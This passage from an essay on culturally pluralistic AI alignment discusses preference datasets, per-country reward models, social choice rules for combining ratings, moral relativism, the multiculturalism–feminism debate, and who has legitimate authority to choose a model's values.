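4. A rater chooses among the four. A religious rater can now pick the answer about faith, and a secular rater can reject it.
5. The chosen and rejected answers form training pairs that contain the difference between these raters.

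This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers, which supports the view that they already have much of what they need but don't use it.

The researchers then checked whether a model could learn more from the contrasting answers. They built three training sets from the opening prompts in PRISM. GPT-4o simulated a rater with one consistent preference, for example for traditional values. The table shows how often this simulated rater preferred Llama-3.3-70B's answers after DPO to the original model's answers, where 50% means no change.

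| Preference to learn | Four independent answers from one model | PRISM's own answers, from 21 models | Four contrasting answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using 21 different models barely helped, because they all wrote similar answers. Supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning also worked better with the contrasting answers. Showing a model ten examples in the prompt worked less well, and with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the contrasting examples did worse than PRISM's for survival values.

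No human judged these results, so although they show that a model can learn a preference from such data, they don't show that religious users would like what it writes. A mostly secular model may write a caricature of religious comfort. It is also limited to the contrasts it has learned. Asked for diverse answers about a wedding in Lagos, it might contrast tradition with personal freedom and miss a difference between Igbo and Yoruba families that matters more to the user. A contributor from the community could write the missing answer, so there is good reason to combine this method with community-written responses.

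### The Community Alignment dataset

The same researchers used contrasting answers to collect a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, with 66% of the comparisons in languages other than English. Annotators chose among three contrasting answers and a default one for the first message of each conversation, and among four contrasting answers in later turns. The researchers instructed them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, so they spoke for themselves rather than for their countries.

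The dataset is better suited to studying disagreement than CARE, where only one person rated each answer. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. With ten raters, a 60–40 split is still hard to tell from an even one, but a developer can see that people disagree. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to reveal some consistent tastes. Annotators also explained their choices in writing for 44% of comparisons, which helps to separate a difference in values from a dislike of long answers.

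Recruitment was harder than the researchers had expected. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The instructions were in English, which probably kept out many less educated people in Brazil and India. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers were able to select 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match their countries' populations, but they could not balance the sample by education.

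### A separate reward model for each country

One way to use such data is to train a model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SCPO to train a reward model on PRISM's ratings for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

SCPO starts from an existing "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. For each pair of answers that, say, a Mexican participant compared, the global model estimates the probability $p$ that the participant's favourite is the better answer. The method then has two steps. Filtering drops the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the participant, since they teach it little about Mexico. In the basic version, these are the pairs with $p$ of at least 0.5. Weighting then reduces the influence of pairs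 on which the two disagree strongly. In the basic version, the weight is

$$W = \min\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\ 1\right).$$

The pair's weight is 0.82 if the global model gives the Mexican participant's favourite answer a 45% chance, and 0.11 if it gives that answer a 10% chance. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement is more likely to be a real cultural difference, while a strong one may be a mistake or an extreme view. That is plausible for careless ratings, but a strong disagreement can also be the most important cultural difference. If the global model strongly favoured secular comfort, SCPO would give little weight to a Mexican participant's choice of the answer about faith.

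SCPO improved predictions modestly. When the researchers started with a small OpenAssistant reward model, ordinary training on all of a country's ratings produced models that predicted participants' choices correctly 62.1% of the time on average, while the best version of SCPO reached 63.4%. The largest gain was in Mexico, where one version scored 67.7%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training. With Tülu 3, a larger and newer reward model, the best version of SCPO averaged 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. Some national scores may depend on very few people, because the study included countries with only a little over 20 participants and the researchers set aside about 15% of participants for testing.

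A second test used only the pairs on which a country's participants had disagreed with the global model. The best version of SCPO was right on 28.7% of them, barely more than ordinary training (27.4%). Filtering without weighting raised this score to 63.0%, but accuracy on all pairs fell to 46.9%, worse than a coin flip, because a model trained only on disagreements learns to disagree too often. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on the disputed pairs as a warning sign and aim for a balance between the two scores. A developer who wants to preserve minority views might reasonably choose a different balance.

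Another objection is that a Mexican reward model hides differences among Mexicans. It replaces one average for the world with one average per country, and Oh and colleagues themselves warn that this can obscure minorities within each country. Their data are in English, so the Mexican average comes only from Mexicans who were comfortable chatting in English.

Smaller groups only partly solve this. Dividing the Community Alignment annotators by five countries, four age bands, two genders and four education levels gives 160 groups averaging about 23 people each. That is too few people to describe a group's opinions reliably, and the members of each group would still disagree.

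### Who rates and how developers combine the ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared the effect of choosing different raters with the effect of technical choices. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each answer had about three raters, who disagreed 85% of the time.

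Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. (These percentages come from a regression and probably describe odds, not points on the rating scale.) But members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44. A model trained on a single "liberal view" of toxicity would therefore lose the disagreement among liberals.

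The researchers then tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Technical choices often made a bigger difference. The next table shows how much toxicity fell, compared with an untuned model, with different ways of handling disagreement.

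| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. With every rating kept, a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no rating (0.242 against 0.198). When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, reduced it by only 0.020.

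Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more views makes models safer. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Averaging the ratings hides disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Part of the advantage over requiring agreement may come from having more data, since that requirement discards most of the answers. The only outcome measured was also toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o mini, and a model could become less toxic while giving everyone the same answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the more general point that training can draw on diverse ratings and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

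Majority voting discards information in other tasks too. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, links majority voting to models that are overconfident on posts raters disagreed about. It also notes that a two-to-one split may mean only that one rater misread the post.

### Combining ratings as an election

A developer who combines conflicting ratings into one training signal is in effect holding an election, often without having chosen the voting rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

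Suppose a community ranks three answers to the question about the cousin: go to the wedding, go to work, or compromise by attending only the ceremony.

| Group | Share | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-minded | 55% | Wedding | Compromise | Work |
| Compromisers | 25% | Compromise | Work | Wedding |
| Work-minded | 20% | Work | Compromise | Wedding |

The Copeland rule counts how many head-to-head majority votes each answer wins. The wedding beats both alternatives by 55 to 45, so it comes first. The Borda rule gives an answer two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. Per 100 people, the compromise gets 125 points, the wedding 110 and work 65, so the compromise comes first.

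Developers use both the Borda and Copeland rules, usually without naming them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model fitted to individual comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as Borda, at least with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. If the developer first replaces the comparisons for each pair of answers with the majority's choice, the result is the Copeland order. This step, which looks like routine data cleaning, could therefore decide whether this community's model recommends the wedding or the compromise.

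Both rules are defensible. Borda favours answers that few people strongly dislike, which can be bland. Copeland follows majority preferences, but here it picks the answer that 45% of people like least.

Borda is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the rated answers include a reworded version of the wedding answer, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With four answers, the rule gives three, two, one or no points. The original wedding answer now beats the compromise by 210 points to 170, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models often produce near-copies. Contrasting answers like those used for Community Alignment should reduce this problem.

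No rule avoids every such fault. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
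- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Conitzer and colleagues note that the usual response is to relax the fourth condition, as the Borda count does. Developers also have to consider dishonest ratings. In one of the paper's examples, two people give an answer a 6 and a third person's honest rating is 3, so the average is 5. The third person can pull the average down to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0 instead. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, since it stays at 6 either way, but it also ignores how strongly people feel.

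Reward models have a weakness that ordinary elections lack, because they score every answer with the same parameters. Adjusting those parameters to fit one comparison also affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first.

A rule can also give each answer a probability instead of choosing one winner. A "maximal lottery" is a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery divides the probability among the three. This preserves a disagreement that voting can't settle, but it doesn't protect minorities. The wedding answer beats each alternative 55 to 45, so a maximal lottery would always choose it.

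A developer has to know that a minority exists before protecting it. One comparison per person isn't enough to reveal one, because a community in which nobody cares much and a community split into two hostile groups can both divide 50–50. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these communities apart under fairly mild assumptions. Collecting several judgements from each contributor can therefore be more useful than collecting the same total number from people who each give one.

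With such data, a developer could pick several winning answers and present them together, but this brings back the problem of unhelpful lists. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest building several models. Each could serve people who give similar ratings, rather than people of the same nationality or age. Two sisters who disagree about cousins would then use different models, and a Mexican and an Italian with similar tastes might share one. Grouping people by ratings reduces the risk of stereotyping, but it could separate people who would benefit from hearing each other's views. Building several models also doesn't help a government or a school that needs one model for everyone.

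## Does a community's prevailing view count as the right answer?

A voting rule can identify the answer a community prefers, and a good survey can show how many people hold each view, but neither can show that the popular answer is correct. "Most people here think a daughter should marry the man her parents choose" is a descriptive claim, which a good survey can check. "A daughter should marry the man her parents choose" is a normative claim, about what people ought to do, and two people who agree on every survey result can still disagree about it.

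Preference data don't record this distinction. A contributor who rates an answer 9 may think that it is true, that it describes local opinion well, or that it recommends the right thing to do, but the training pair looks the same in every case. Guo and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by leaving controversial topics out of CARE, but users will still ask models about those topics.

### What community members can settle

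How much a community's word is worth depends on the kind of question.

| Question | What community members can settle | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Can an electric fan kill someone who sleeps in a closed room? | That many South Koreans have long believed it, so a host may worry about a guest who leaves one running | Whether it is true (it isn't) |
| Should I take a potted plant to a colleague in hospital in Osaka? | Nearly everything, including who would mind and what to take instead | Whether this colleague would like one anyway |
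| Should I marry the man my parents have chosen? | What most families expect, how relatives would react to a refusal, and who could mediate | Whether she should marry him |

If everyone in the community changed their minds, the fan would still be harmless, but the potted plant would become a good present, because the rule against it consists only of what people expect and how they take it. The marriage case is harder. Some philosophers think the right answer would change with the community's standards. Others think it would stay the same, and that the community would have either corrected a mistake or made one.

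Developers don't have to resolve this dispute to justify giving different advice in different places. A woman whose relatives would cut her off for refusing needs different advice from one whose relatives would complain for a week, even if the same moral standard applies to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) makes this point about polygamy. Someone who judges actions by their consequences could call polygamy right in one society and wrong in another because its effects differ, and both judgements could be true without qualification. The dispute matters if developers go further and have a model present the majority's moral view as correct.

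### The relativist argument for local values

The encyclopedia separates two ideas that people often run together. Descriptive moral relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than whatever they agree on. Metaethical moral relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. An argument for training on local values could use both:

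1. Communities disagree deeply about moral questions, including who should choose a daughter's husband.
2. Reason and evidence can't settle many of these disagreements, because each community starts from different basic standards.
3. So a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a community's standards.
4. A user belongs to a particular community, and its standards are the views that most of its members hold.
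5. A model should give users the answers that are true for them.
6. So developers should train the model to present a community's prevailing moral views as the right answers for its members.

Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz and David Wong have defended versions of the first three steps, but a developer would have to add the rest.

The first premise is partly true. Some disagreements that look moral are about facts. For example, parents may believe that love matches usually end in abandonment while their daughter doesn't, though they all want her to be happy. Critics also complain that anthropologists have depicted cultures as separate and uniform, when they overlap and change. Taras and colleagues found that most variation in work-related values lies within countries, which fits the critics' view better.

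Even if the first two premises are true, the third doesn't follow. Historians may never settle how a particular pharaoh died, but nobody concludes that the cause of death is relative to a school of historians. Moral disagreement could instead lead someone to scepticism, the view that we can't know moral truths, or to the view that moral judgements are neither true nor false. A relativist has to show that relativism explains the disagreement better than these alternatives.

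Relativism has some trouble explaining disagreement. If a mother says that arranged marriage is right by her community's standards, and an outsider says that it is wrong by the standards of their own, both can be correct, just as an act can be legal in one country and illegal in another. However, most people who argue about marriage think they are contradicting each other. A relativist can reply that they are mistaken about this, but relativism is then a proposal to change how people think about morality and needs to be defended as one.

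The fourth premise causes the most trouble for training. If prevailing views make moral answers true, a woman who says that her community is wrong about marriage is mistaken by definition, and so is every reformer until a majority agrees. Relativists can reply that moral truth depends on what a community's fundamental standards imply, which its members may misjudge. For example, if a community holds that parents must never harm their children, that standard might rule out pressing an unwilling daughter to marry, even if most parents haven't drawn that conclusion.

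This reply allows the dissident to be right, but it weakens the argument for training on a community's answers. Surveys and ratings record what people think, and on this version of relativism most of them could be wrong about what their own standards require. On another version, a community's standards are the ones its members have agreed to through bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a few powerful members may have dictated the terms, in which case it is unclear why the agreement should bind the weaker members.

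Nearly everyone also belongs to several communities. A 24-year-old in Lagos may be Igbo, Catholic, Nigerian and a software engineer, and these groups may disagree about her marriage. There is no neutral way to choose which group's standards determine what is true for her, and the choice is itself a moral decision. A developer could avoid the problem by treating moral truth as relative to each individual, but then the community's opinion would have no special authority, and the model would do better to ask the user what she thinks.

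### Why relativism doesn't require tolerance

The fifth premise is also a moral claim, so by the argument's own reasoning it is true only for communities whose standards support it. In the most common form of relativism, people judge others by their own standards. A Californian developer could therefore judge a marriage in Lahore by Californian standards, and train a model accordingly, without making a mistake by relativist standards.

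The same problem affects the popular belief that relativists must be tolerant. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. People often take this as a reason not to interfere with other cultures. But if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. A society with a strong duty to convert its neighbours would be right, by its own standards, to interfere with them.

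Wong tried to connect relativism to tolerance with an extra principle: we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If a society restricts its press for the good of the community, and free speech has no authority there, outsiders may be unable to justify interfering in a way its members would have reason to accept. This gives a reason for restraint only to people who already accept the principle. Some studies have found that relativists tend to be more tolerant than other people, but this psychological finding doesn't show that relativism implies tolerance.

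Wong's later view is the most useful for thinking about models. He holds that more than one morality can be true, but that human needs and the purposes of morality limit which ones. Two communities may rank family loyalty and individual rights differently without either being mistaken, but some ways of treating people are wrong everywhere. The philosopher Philippa Foot similarly thought that some moral truths are objective, such as the wrongness of the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews, but that not every moral disagreement has a single answer.

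A developer who accepted this mixed view would let a model's advice on cousins and weddings vary a great deal between communities, but its view of violence hardly at all. The mixed view still wouldn't make the majority right about the marriage. Where universal limits leave a question open, someone has to decide whether to follow the group's ranking or the individual's, and the standard objections to relativism apply again.

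### Other reasons to defer

A developer can reject relativism and still think that a model should often defer to local views. One reason is humility. For much of modern history, most Europeans took the superiority of their values for granted, and a developer in San Francisco may know little about what marriage does for a family in Lahore. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that we should presume that cultures have equal worth. This presumption can be wrong, but anyone who rejects it has to give reasons.

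The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh thinks that judgements across cultures become difficult once they go beyond obvious physical and psychological harm. In some societies, he writes in *Varied Moral World*, people treat women as inferior when they are young but revere them once they become grandmothers, so it isn't easy to measure how unequal the sexes are over a lifetime. Developers also need humility about local opinion. If they don't know who is right about a marriage, they have a reason to explain several views and ask questions, but not to present the most popular view as correct.

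Another reason is self-determination. People who have to live with a custom have a stronger claim to decide its future than a company that sells them software. They may decide badly, but this alone doesn't entitle an outsider to decide for them. Parekh adds that a community under constant attack from outside tends to close ranks and lose the confidence to reform. But the daughter also has to live with the custom, so respect for self-determination doesn't give a developer a reason to prefer the community's decision to hers.

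Models' default answers already reflect a viewpoint. Most models lean towards self-expression values, and a reply such as "it's your life, so it's your choice" sounds neutral mainly to people who already agree with it. Parekh warns liberals against assuming that liberal principles and good principles are the same thing. The literary theorist Homi Bhabha similarly objects in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* to making Western liberalism both "measure and mentor" of minority cultures. These points are a good answer to the objection that local training would bias a neutral model, but they don't show that the local majority's view is better than the one it replaces.

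### Who needs protection from whom?

The case for self-determination leads to an old dispute about minorities inside minorities. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka defends group rights on liberal grounds. He argues that freedom means choosing among options, and that a person's culture supplies those options and makes them meaningful. Members of a minority may therefore need special rights to be on an equal footing with the majority, whose culture is secure without them.

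Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claim a group might make. External protections, such as guaranteed seats in a parliament or public funding for schools in a minority's language, shield the group from the decisions of the larger society. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of the group's own members, for instance by forbidding them to leave its religion. Kymlicka supports many external protections but rejects internal restrictions, because people must be free to question and revise the practices they inherited. However, he doesn't think outsiders should force "national minorities", such as indigenous peoples, to become liberal.

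A model trained on Igbo answers can be an external protection, because it keeps Igbo users from getting an American answer to a question about an Igbo funeral. If the same model tells an Igbo woman that she must obey her parents, it is closer to an internal restriction. The comparison isn't exact, because the model can't compel her and she can ignore it or try another, though she may have turned to it because she had nobody else to ask.

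The political theorist Susan Moller Okin doubted that the two kinds of claim are so easy to separate. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* and a longer companion article, *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she argued that much of the control of women happens at home, where neither courts nor political theorists see it. A group can grant women the vote and equal access to public office while families still decide whom their daughters marry. She thought virtually no culture, majority or minority, would pass Kymlicka's test of non-discrimination if he applied it to private life.

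Okin also challenged the link between culture and freedom. She argued that a girl's place within her culture matters at least as much to her self-respect and ability to choose as whether the culture survives. She cited Laurie Olsen's study of immigrants in a California high school, where the young men tended to feel that they could choose between two cultures, while the young women felt that they had to navigate between them, with considerable harm to themselves. Many of the young women valued their roots but were distressed by the limits their families placed on them.

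Okin's sharpest disagreement was with Chandran Kukathas, who thought a liberal state should mostly leave cultural communities alone. He allowed that if a woman forced into marriage appealed to the state, it should annul the marriage. Okin replied that a family has many ways to make sure she never appeals. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas later agreed that feminism and multiculturalism are in real tension.

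### The critics' replies

Okin's critics accepted part of her argument. Parekh, for example, called forced marriage and the suppression of women evil "on any conceivable moral ground." But he objected to the idea that women who don't share a feminist view must be victims of false consciousness, because it denies them the equality that feminists defend. He described Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves. They did so partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated, reasons that someone who saw the headscarf only as submission would miss.

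Bhabha thought that Okin had made minority cultures look uniform by relying on criminal cases, such as kidnappings by Hmong men. He argued that the Western home is no model of equality, since one woman in ten in London had suffered an assault by her partner in 1993. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, the legal scholar Leti Volpp argues that setting feminism against multiculturalism assumes that minority women are victims of their cultures. She says it also hides the other forces that affect these women and the choices they make under patriarchy. Azizah al-Hibri, another critic, called Western feminists' wish to rescue such women "condescending, even patriarchal", as quoted in a set of reading questions from MIT OpenCourseWare.

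In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin noted that Parekh himself had conceded that women are often brainwashed. She argued that older women may defend a custom that once constrained them because it is hard to question something that has shaped one's whole life, because having endured a constraint can create a need to impose it on the next generation, and because their standing may depend on having raised their daughters to comply. She concluded that anyone negotiating with a group should hear its young women separately. Bhabha had said this smacked of "divide and rule", but Okin answered that she wanted to hear the local feminist voices he accused her of ignoring.

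Her advice applies directly to the choice of contributors. Aya's volunteers were mostly young, as she would want, but they were also mostly men.

The dispute is also easier to handle in a conversation than in a law. A legislature has to make one rule for women who resent a custom and women who embrace it, so it has to guess how many there are of each and how far to trust what they say. A model usually responds to one woman at a time and can ask her what she wants.

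### Cultures without sharp edges

Kymlicka's defence and Okin's criticism both treat "a culture" as something that can survive, die out or oppress people. The philosopher Uma Narayan warns that this way of talking can mislead both defenders and critics. In *Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures* (2000), she describes feminists who stopped generalising about "all women" and began generalising about "Indian women" or "Muslim women". The new categories still presented people with very different values and politics as if they were alike. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), she argues that some forms of relativism depend on the same mistake, because saying that a practice is "right for them" assumes that "they" agree about it.

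The political theorist Seyla Benhabib argues in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that cultures are not clearly defined wholes, because their members dispute where the boundaries lie. On this view, a community's prevailing opinion about marriage, for example, is the current state of an argument among its members. A model trained on that opinion could keep repeating it after the community's views have changed, and could help the side whose view prevailed when the developer collected the data. Developers also take a position when they label a dataset. Whether or not they count answers from Christian Egyptians or the children of migrants as "Arab", someone in the community will disagree.

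Taken too far, this criticism would make it impossible to say anything about a community. The political theorist Anne Phillips explains in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007) that she worried anxiety about cultural imperialism had left feminists unable to call any practice oppressive. A reasonable middle course is to say how many people hold a view. "Most families in this town expect to be consulted about a marriage" can be true without implying that the expectation is essential to the culture, or that a woman who rejects it belongs to the community any less.

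### Three ways to answer a daughter

Suppose a 23-year-old woman tells a model that her parents have found her a husband. She has met him twice and doesn't want to marry him, and she asks what to do. About 70% of adults in her community think a daughter should accept her parents' choice unless she has a serious objection. A developer could train the model to follow any of three policies.

| Policy | A typical reply | Cost to a daughter who disagrees |
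|---|---|---|
| Report the views held | Explains that most people would expect her to accept, that many wouldn't, and why each side thinks so | She learns that she is outnumbered and still doesn't know what to do |
| Adapt advice to her setting | Suggests asking for more time, finding an aunt who could speak for her, and giving reasons her parents would respect | She may spend her effort working within a custom that she would prefer to reject outright |
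| Endorse the majority view | Tells her that her parents know best and that she should agree | The model treats her as mistaken and adds to the pressure on her |

Reporting the prevailing view seems to be the safest policy, but the report's accuracy matters a great deal to a daughter who disagrees with that view. Pothugunta and Lalor found that, on some subjects, models overstated how widely people share the prevailing view. An accurate total can also mislead her. Suppose women under 30 make up 15% of adults, and 40% of them think a daughter should accept her parents' choice, compared with 75% of everyone else. The total is about 70%, and if she hears only that figure, she won't learn that most women her age agree with her.

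Adapting usually helps her most, because it uses local knowledge to get her what she wants. A sympathetic aunt's help may achieve more than a speech about autonomy. But a model has to adapt to someone's aims, and her father could ask it how to persuade her. It is reasonable to help him explain what he sees in the man, but not to help him frighten her or hide the man's debts. A model can't work out where to stop from knowledge of local custom.

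Endorsing the majority view is the hardest policy to defend. It depends on something like the relativist argument, and it treats the opinion of 70% of a community as an instruction for everyone. Developers could adopt it unintentionally by tuning a model on the judgements of raters who reward answers for taking the expected side, as the raters in the study by Altinisik and colleagues did.

A model's defaults can also fail dissenters. In a community where nearly everyone chooses their own spouse, the dissenter may be a daughter who wants her parents to arrange her marriage. A model that congratulates her on escaping arranged marriage, or answers as if someone is forcing her into it, imposes a majority view in the same way.

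### A floor of human rights

Local knowledge isn't enough to decide when a model should refuse to help a family, so many people would add a minimum standard that no local majority can override. Human rights are the obvious candidate. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage. Under this standard, a model would not help anyone force a marriage, and it would tell a woman under threat about the law and where to get help, even if most of her community supported the match.

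Critics call this standard parochial, meaning that it presents the values of one part of the world as everyone's, and they have some evidence. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948. The 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women drew more reservations (refusals by a state to accept part of a treaty) than any other human rights treaty, according to a 2001 talk by Okin, also called *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*. India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel were among the countries that objected to its article on equality in marriage, and most objectors appealed to religion or culture. The United States has never ratified the treaty.

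These facts are less damaging than they seem. Okin observes that none of the states behind the 1948 declaration gave women equal legal rights at the time, so equality between the sexes was hardly an established custom for the West to export. After campaigning by women's groups from many poorer countries, governments at a 1995 conference in Beijing agreed that states must protect human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". Bhabha, who is critical of using Western liberalism as a standard, notes that Asian and Middle Eastern feminists have been working through its contradictions since the 1920s.

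The reservations also came from governments, and a government that objects to equality in marriage may not represent the views of the women it governs. Okin thought it significant that states accept culture as an excuse far more readily for treating women unequally than for racial discrimination or whaling.

Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is right, either. Anyone who objects that a universal standard is parochial already accepts one, namely that it is wrong anywhere for people to impose their own values on others. They then have to explain why such a standard should protect communities from outsiders but not daughters from their communities.

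The charge is stronger against a high floor than a low one. In her 2001 talk, Okin proposed that groups seeking official recognition in a liberal society should first have to make their marriage and divorce laws equal. Parekh would demand respect for certain basic rights "but go no further". He argues that nobody can measure inequality precisely beyond a certain point, so outsiders who set conditions risk missionary zeal. Both agree that nobody may force a woman to marry, and a developer can enforce that rule with some confidence. A model can describe the disagreement over how a couple should divide housework, or whether parents should introduce potential spouses, and help users with what they want to do.

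Even the low floor is hard to define, because consent comes in degrees. A woman may say yes because she likes the man, because she trusts her parents, or because they would disown her if she refused. Okin uses the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people's power within a relationship depends on how easily they can leave it. A daughter with no income may have little room to object. If a woman writes "my parents have found me a husband," a model can't tell which of these situations she is in, but it can ask whether she feels able to say no and what would happen if she did. Treating every arranged marriage as forced would insult the many women who wanted theirs. Developers still have to decide how much pressure is too much, and whoever decides needs the standing to do so for people in Lahore and Lagos.

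## Who has the authority to decide which perspective a model is taught?

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, which is different from making it well. Suppose a company in California trains a model that gives a 23-year-old in Lahore excellent advice about her marriage, better than any local committee would have written. People in Lahore could still object that it wasn't the company's decision to make. A council that a community elected may have the right to choose a model's answers and still choose them badly.

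### Why being right isn't enough

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, building it into a model would impose one group's values on people who reject them. The discoverer couldn't convince everyone, because, as John Rawls held, reasonable people have different beliefs about how to live, and evidence and argument alone won't bring them to agree. With a powerful technology, imposing those values could become a form of domination. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles, given that people will go on disagreeing.

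He considers three ways of doing this. One is to look for an "overlapping consensus", a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, but the rights with the most support, such as protection from violence, settle few of the questions that users ask. Another is to imagine people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be either the daughter or the father in Lahore would probably reject a model that always sides with parents. The third is to combine people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or by voting and public discussion.

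Agreement behind the veil of ignorance is only hypothetical. Gabriel argues that in a democratic process people actively endorse the result, which makes it binding in a way that good reasons alone can't. He thinks less powerful systems may not need such endorsement. He also admits that voting could lead to a regress, since somebody first has to decide who votes and how.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that two common aims for models, following the user's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, don't give the other people affected a reason to accept what the model does. They propose that models should follow principles produced by a fair process for dealing with competing claims. In the marriage case, the parents and the proposed husband also have claims, although only the daughter is talking to the model.

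These arguments suggest four tests for anyone who chooses the perspective a model learns:

- **Authorisation:** Did the people the model is meant to serve give the decision-maker this task, directly or through a body they accept?
- **Accountability:** Does the decision-maker have to explain its choices to them, and can they penalise or replace it?
- **Contest and correction:** Can someone who thinks an answer is wrong challenge it, and does a successful challenge change the model?
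- **Inclusion:** Do the people affected have a say, including those with little power inside the community?

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that principles for AI can't be legitimate unless people first have the right to speak about them and influence them. It also gives a practical reason for inclusion: nobody has a monopoly on the truth, so a wider group is more likely to notice mistakes.

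Decision-makers can meet each test to varying degrees, and they should have to meet the tests more fully when more is at stake. For example, a developer needs very little authority to have a model warn people against bringing potted plants to hospital patients in Japan, but much more to decide what it tells a daughter about obeying her parents.

### Developers

Developers currently make most of these choices, often through decisions that look merely technical. Guo and colleagues chose the raters for CARE, left out controversial topics, and asked annotators to judge cultural appropriateness. The Community Alignment researchers instead asked annotators for their own opinions. Different topics, instructions or raters could have produced a different model.

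Raters then use their own judgement to decide which answer is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and compares raters to judges, who apply abstract principles to particular cases. A rater who puts reducing a patient's anxiety first will prefer a different answer from one who ranks another principle higher. The paper argues that current methods allow too much of this discretion and that hardly anyone examines it.

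Publishing a list of principles doesn't solve the problem. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that in a substantial part of the data that raters label, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Many of a developer's choices become visible only in the answers its model gives users. An auditor who tests a model on a fixed set of English prompts could therefore miss what it tells women who write to it in Urdu.

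The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that every model needs some default, and developers know how the system works and can fix it within days. They face lawsuits if it does harm, and dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor. They can also publish their rules, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model asked a moral question should generally explain the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. This is close to a policy of reporting the views people hold, except that the model should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

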